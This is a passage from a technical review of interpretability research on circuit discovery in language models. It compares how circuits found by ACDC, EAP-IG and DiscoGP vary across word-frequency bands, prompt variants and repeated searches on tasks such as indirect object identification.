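Circuits from the same band overlap slightly more than circuits from different bands, and the difference is statistically clear in every model. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words are also bigger. These structural differences have little effect on what the circuits do, since each works almost as well on other bands as on its own. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch between structure and function phantom specialization. Someone who compared only the edges might conclude that the models have partly separate machinery for rare words.

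Pythia-1.4B is an exception to the averages. Its circuits from the two rarer bands were right 92.1 per cent of the time on the two more common bands, but its circuits from the more common bands were right only 71.7 per cent of the time on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size, since the rare-word circuits contain most of the edges in the common-word circuits. That explanation is plausible, but it means the common-word circuits in this model lack something needed for rare words.

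They also looked for a shared core. The edges that appear in all five conditions kept 71 per cent of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14 per cent in the largest. Adding the edges that appear in three or four conditions closed at least 99 per cent of the remaining gap in every model above 70M parameters. The edges common to all the circuits can be too few to preserve accuracy even if every circuit performs the same steps, because when a step can use any of several edges, each search may keep a different one.

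One of their tests is less convincing than it looks. They report that adding the edges found in only one condition to the universal core helped other conditions 81 to 97 per cent as much as the condition the edges came from. But in all five models, the gain equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, for example 0.76 in Pythia-1.4B, and elsewhere they say that edges found in only one condition add almost nothing. The test therefore probably added everything a circuit had outside the core. That still supports the claim that whole circuits transfer, but it doesn't isolate the effect of edges found in only one condition.

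In another test, they took the residual stream at the final position from a prompt in one band and inserted it into a prompt from another. In models above 70M, the output followed the inserted stream at least 94 per cent of the time, and swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within a band. However, the swaps worked best in late layers, where the stream may already contain the answer, in which case they could succeed even if the model computed the answer differently in each band.

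The models did settle on an answer later for rare words (78 to 90 per cent of the way through the layers) than for common words (61 to 72 per cent). The full models showed the same delay as the circuits, so pruning didn't cause it.

### Would the tests notice two mechanisms?

Finding no functional difference means little unless the tests can detect one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determines whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six, the rules clearly relied on different components after the first layer, because ablating the attention heads there damaged only copying and ablating the MLPs damaged only the memorised answers.

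In these six models, ACDC circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for different rules. Circuits of these sizes would overlap by 14 per cent by chance. The edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The tests can therefore detect two mechanisms when one runs through attention and the other through MLPs. They might still miss two mechanisms that share most of their components, which seems more likely for rare and common words.

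A replication of the main comparison tested subject-verb agreement, with 75 more circuits. The model had to choose "is" or "are" when a noun of the opposite number stood between the subject and the verb. Circuits again transferred well between word-frequency bands, and the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of a circuit's accuracy. Only Pythia-410M's circuits had a statistically clear advantage, of 1.9 percentage points, on the band used to find them. But circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, and circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as circuits from the same band. The replication therefore supports the claim that different-looking circuits can be interchangeable, but not the claim that word frequency changes their structure.

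The study covers one family of models and relies mainly on ACDC. Bayat Makou and colleagues also tried EAP-IG, which selected substantially different edges but likewise gave no consistent advantage to a circuit's own band. They did not try trained masks. On the copying task, they could reliably detect only advantages above roughly 1 to 3 percentage points, depending on the model. Their circuits also merge token positions, a limit discussed earlier.

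### Looking for a second circuit on purpose

Chen, Jin and colleagues went further and penalised the search for finding the same circuit again. They used DiscoGP to find sheaves, but trained masks only on edges, not on weights. After finding one sheaf, they ran the search again with an extra term in the loss:

λ × (1 / number of edges in the graph) × (sum of σ(l) over the edges in the earlier sheaf)

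Here σ(l) is the probability that an edge's mask is on, so the term makes it costly to reuse an edge.

On IOI, this produced two sheaves, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both gave the right name every time, yet they shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1 per cent. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. On Docstring and several grammar tasks, pairs of sheaves overlapped by 5 to 11 per cent, and their accuracies were above 91 per cent.

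The two IOI sheaves differ more in their edges than in their nodes. Their nodes overlap by 64 per cent, but each sheaf includes about 70 per cent of all nodes, so two random sets of that size would overlap by about 54 per cent.

Chen, Jin and colleagues' own figures cast doubt on their conclusion that both mechanisms are present and active when the model runs normally. When they removed the first sheaf and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, about what guessing would give. Yet the model still had 1,193 of the second sheaf's 1,289 edges, which should have kept accuracy up if that sheaf had been working independently. The second sheaf may have needed the 96 edges it shared with the first, or other parts of the model may have outweighed its effect on the output. The result therefore shows that each set of edges works alone, but not that the two act as separate mechanisms when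 the whole model is running.

They then collected 20 IOI sheaves with the penalty and 20 without it.

| Search | Edges per sheaf, average | Average accuracy | Edges in all 20 | Edges in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different random starts | 987 | 99.95% | 20 | 6,560 |
| With the overlap penalty | 929 | 99.6% | 11 | 7,382 |

They take the shrinking intersection as evidence against a common core, but 20 random sets of this size would almost certainly share no edges. With the penalty, the intersection reached 11 edges at the sixteenth sheaf and stayed there. Those 11 edges alone were over 90 per cent accurate, so they look like a small common core, at least for doing the task with everything else set to zero. Even without the penalty, one pair of sheaves from different random starts overlapped by 18.5 per cent, about 12 times the overlap expected by chance, so the search clearly favours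 some edges.

The three-edge sheaf described earlier came from these 11 edges. When the researchers forbade all three, DiscoGP could no longer find an IOI sheaf with more than 80 per cent accuracy. It succeeded when they split the prompts by name order and searched each half separately, so they conclude that no edge is indispensable. But splitting the prompts makes the task easier. If the right name always comes first, a circuit can answer by copying the first name, without detecting which name occurs twice. So the experiment shows only that the three edges aren't needed for the two easier tasks.

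### An argument from counting

Chen, Jin and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for why many circuits should exist. Suppose four edges raise the logit difference by 1, 2, 3 and 4. Keeping the edges worth 1 and 4 has the same effect as keeping those worth 2 and 3, although the two pairs share no edges. We should expect more such coincidences as the number of edges grows.

To make this precise, they describe a circuit's effect as a list of D numbers, the changes it makes to the outputs on a set of prompts. If a circuit has s edges and each edge changes any output by at most B, every number in the list lies between −sB and sB. Dividing that range into cells of width δ gives at most

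(2sB/δ + 1)ᴰ

cells, with 2sB/δ rounded up. If there are more circuits than cells, two circuits must fall into the same cell, so their effects differ by at most δ. With even more circuits, two in the same cell must also have few edges in common. If the full model prefers its answer by a wide enough margin, small differences in the outputs don't change that answer.

The argument relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that the effects of edges add up, using a straight-line approximation around a reference such as the full model, but the circuits leave out about 97 per cent of the edges. Effects clearly don't add up in the IOI circuit, where backup heads change their output when the name movers are removed. The counting also shows only that two circuits agree with each other, and two useless circuits could also agree. To conclude that both match the full model, the proof assumes that a pruned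 model's logits stay close to the full model's, which is most of what it was meant to prove.

The guarantee also covers only a small set of numbers. The proof counts one edge per head or MLP layer, which makes 156 in GPT-2 Small. Even with only two cells for each number, the possible circuits can cover only about 150 numbers, or 150 prompts with one logit difference each. The argument makes it plausible that different circuits can have similar effects, but the experiments are better evidence that this happens on IOI.

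### Every circuit in a tiny network

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but listing them is possible in a very small network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 gave the right answer every time.

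To work out what each circuit computes, they then assigned each neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. Each circuit allowed 536 assignments on average, for a total of 45,543 across all the circuits. So even a researcher who had settled on one circuit would not know which algorithm it followed.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the reason networks have so many.

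These counts make the problem look worse than it would be in practice. Adding a useless edge to a working circuit produces what counts as a second circuit, so many of the 85 may be near-copies. Researchers would normally prefer the smallest circuit, but Méloux and colleagues found that preferring sparse circuits still left more than one candidate. They also question whether one extra node justifies rejecting a different explanation, and add that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the aim is only to predict or control what the network does.

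### Different prompts for the same task

The frequency experiment changed only the words of the prompt. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) also changed its form in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They wrote several variants of each task, such as IOI with two people or three, in the active or passive voice, or with single letters instead of names. They used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant, then tested it on the others. A transfer failed if the circuit was less faithful on the new variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than the estimated noise. The table adds up the results for GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the tasks each model could do.

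| Task | Works in both directions | Works in one direction | Works in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding ("The key is in box D … Box D contains the") | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Some of the losses were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on prompts about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those prompts but 0.27 on prompts about the eighth.

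A failed transfer suggests that two variants use different mechanisms, but it could also mean that the search missed an edge. These circuits consist of the top 5 per cent of edges by EAP-IG score, a selection method that did badly on the copying task in Pythia. The noise estimate comes from resampling the test prompts, so it doesn't include variation between repeated searches on the same variant. The four IOI pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for different mechanisms. The much more common one-way failures could mean that one variant just needs a few extra steps.

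Rai and colleagues also show that a circuit with high faithfulness can still combine different mechanisms. In Llama, the circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and the circuit for entity binding had a faithfulness of 0.12 on addition. They then ran one search on an equal mixture of both tasks. The resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as high as the separate circuits scored on their own tasks. Almost all its edges were in at least one of those circuits. If a model uses two mechanisms for a single task, an ordinary search could merge them in the same way.

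To address this, they group the prompts before the search. They record which edges have high attribution scores on each prompt, cluster prompts with similar patterns, and find one circuit per cluster. For the seven pairs of variants where each variant's circuit failed on the other, the clusters largely separated the two variants. In four of the seven, each cluster's circuit also worked mainly on its own variant. For the other pairs, clustering did not consistently separate the circuits better than random grouping did, so the clusters are a starting point for further tests.

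A circuit can also describe a single prompt. Franco, Rohr and colleagues introduced ACC++ in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026). The method traces why each head attends where it does. It splits the output of every earlier component into signals along directions that the head's queries and keys can read. It then removes these signals, starting with the largest estimated effect, until the head's attention to the chosen token falls below a threshold. Repeating this for the heads that sent the signals gives a circuit from one run of the model, without a corrupted prompt.

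They traced IOI prompts with 15 wordings and both name orders. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two families, one for each name order, and the wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, they fell into many smaller families that depended on the wording. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), which builds circuits from sparse autoencoder features, also found subtle differences between the circuits for the two name orders in GPT-2 Small.

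Name mover head 9.9 belongs to both of GPT-2 Small's families but receives different signals in each. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that a language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair". This signal can't identify the right name when that name comes first, and on those prompts head 9.9 uses more general cues about sentence structure. The labels are only suggestive, since 63 per cent of the signals in GPT-2 Small had a label that clearly fitted them better than chance.

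The same head appears in both families but uses different information in each, so a list of components would miss the difference. In the frequency experiment, by contrast, different edges performed the same function. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that Franco and colleagues did not test whether a circuit from one family works on the other. Without that test, we know that the signals differ between families, but not how much the difference affects the answer.

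### What produces the extra circuits?

Separate searches may find different circuits because individual steps in the computation have interchangeable edges. The searches can then disagree about which edge to keep at each step, while removing a whole circuit still breaks the behaviour. This fits the results better than the model computing the answer by several complete routes at once, in which case removing one circuit should leave another that works. On the copying task, removing any of the 75 circuits brings accuracy to zero or almost zero, and removing an IOI sheaf doesn't leave a working circuit either.

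Backup heads are a special case of this redundancy, so a search that happens to discard the name movers early may build its circuit from backups. Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that backups can't explain their sheaves, because the alternatives are already active in the full model. Comparing each head's contribution in the sheaf and in the full model would test this directly, since a backup should be much more active in the sheaf.

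ACDC's greedy search causes some of the variation, since shuffling the order of its search changes about half of its IOI circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues add that edges selected in only one condition tend to rank near or below the cut-off when scored by EAP-IG. A slight change in the prompts could change whether ACDC keeps these edges. But Edge Pruning and DiscoGP, which train all the masks together, also give different circuits from different starts, so greedy search can't explain all of the variation.

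The search may also create solutions that the full model doesn't use, as discussed in the section on training masks. In line with this, circuits vary less under stricter conditions. ACDC's circuits agree with each other more when removed edges carry resampled activations instead of zeros, and Edge Pruning's agree more when they must match all the model's probabilities. Much of the apparent variation in IOI circuits therefore comes from how loosely the search defines success, though some remains under the stricter settings.

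### Working with more than one circuit

A single search is best treated as one sample. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches on fresh prompts, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the edges that most of the searches find. They report that combining searches raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points, but they credit this to majority voting in one place and to keeping the edges from every search in another. With ACDC, shuffling the order of the heads for each search also makes sense.

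Majority voting can drop a step when several edges can substitute for one another. If any one of three edges is enough and three searches each keep a different one, no edge gets a majority and the combined circuit loses the step. So the combined circuit needs its own test, with only its selected edges intact. Publishing how often each edge appeared also helps, because edges that replace one another across searches are probably substitutes.

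Before claiming that two kinds of prompt use different mechanisms, one should test each circuit on both kinds and compare the losses with those between repeated searches on the same kind. If the circuits look different but work equally well on both kinds, the searches probably kept different substitutes. If each circuit fails on the other's prompts, finding a larger circuit for each kind can show whether the search missed some edges. Even if the circuits share heads, the inputs to those heads are worth checking, because head 9.9 can copy the right name for different reasons.
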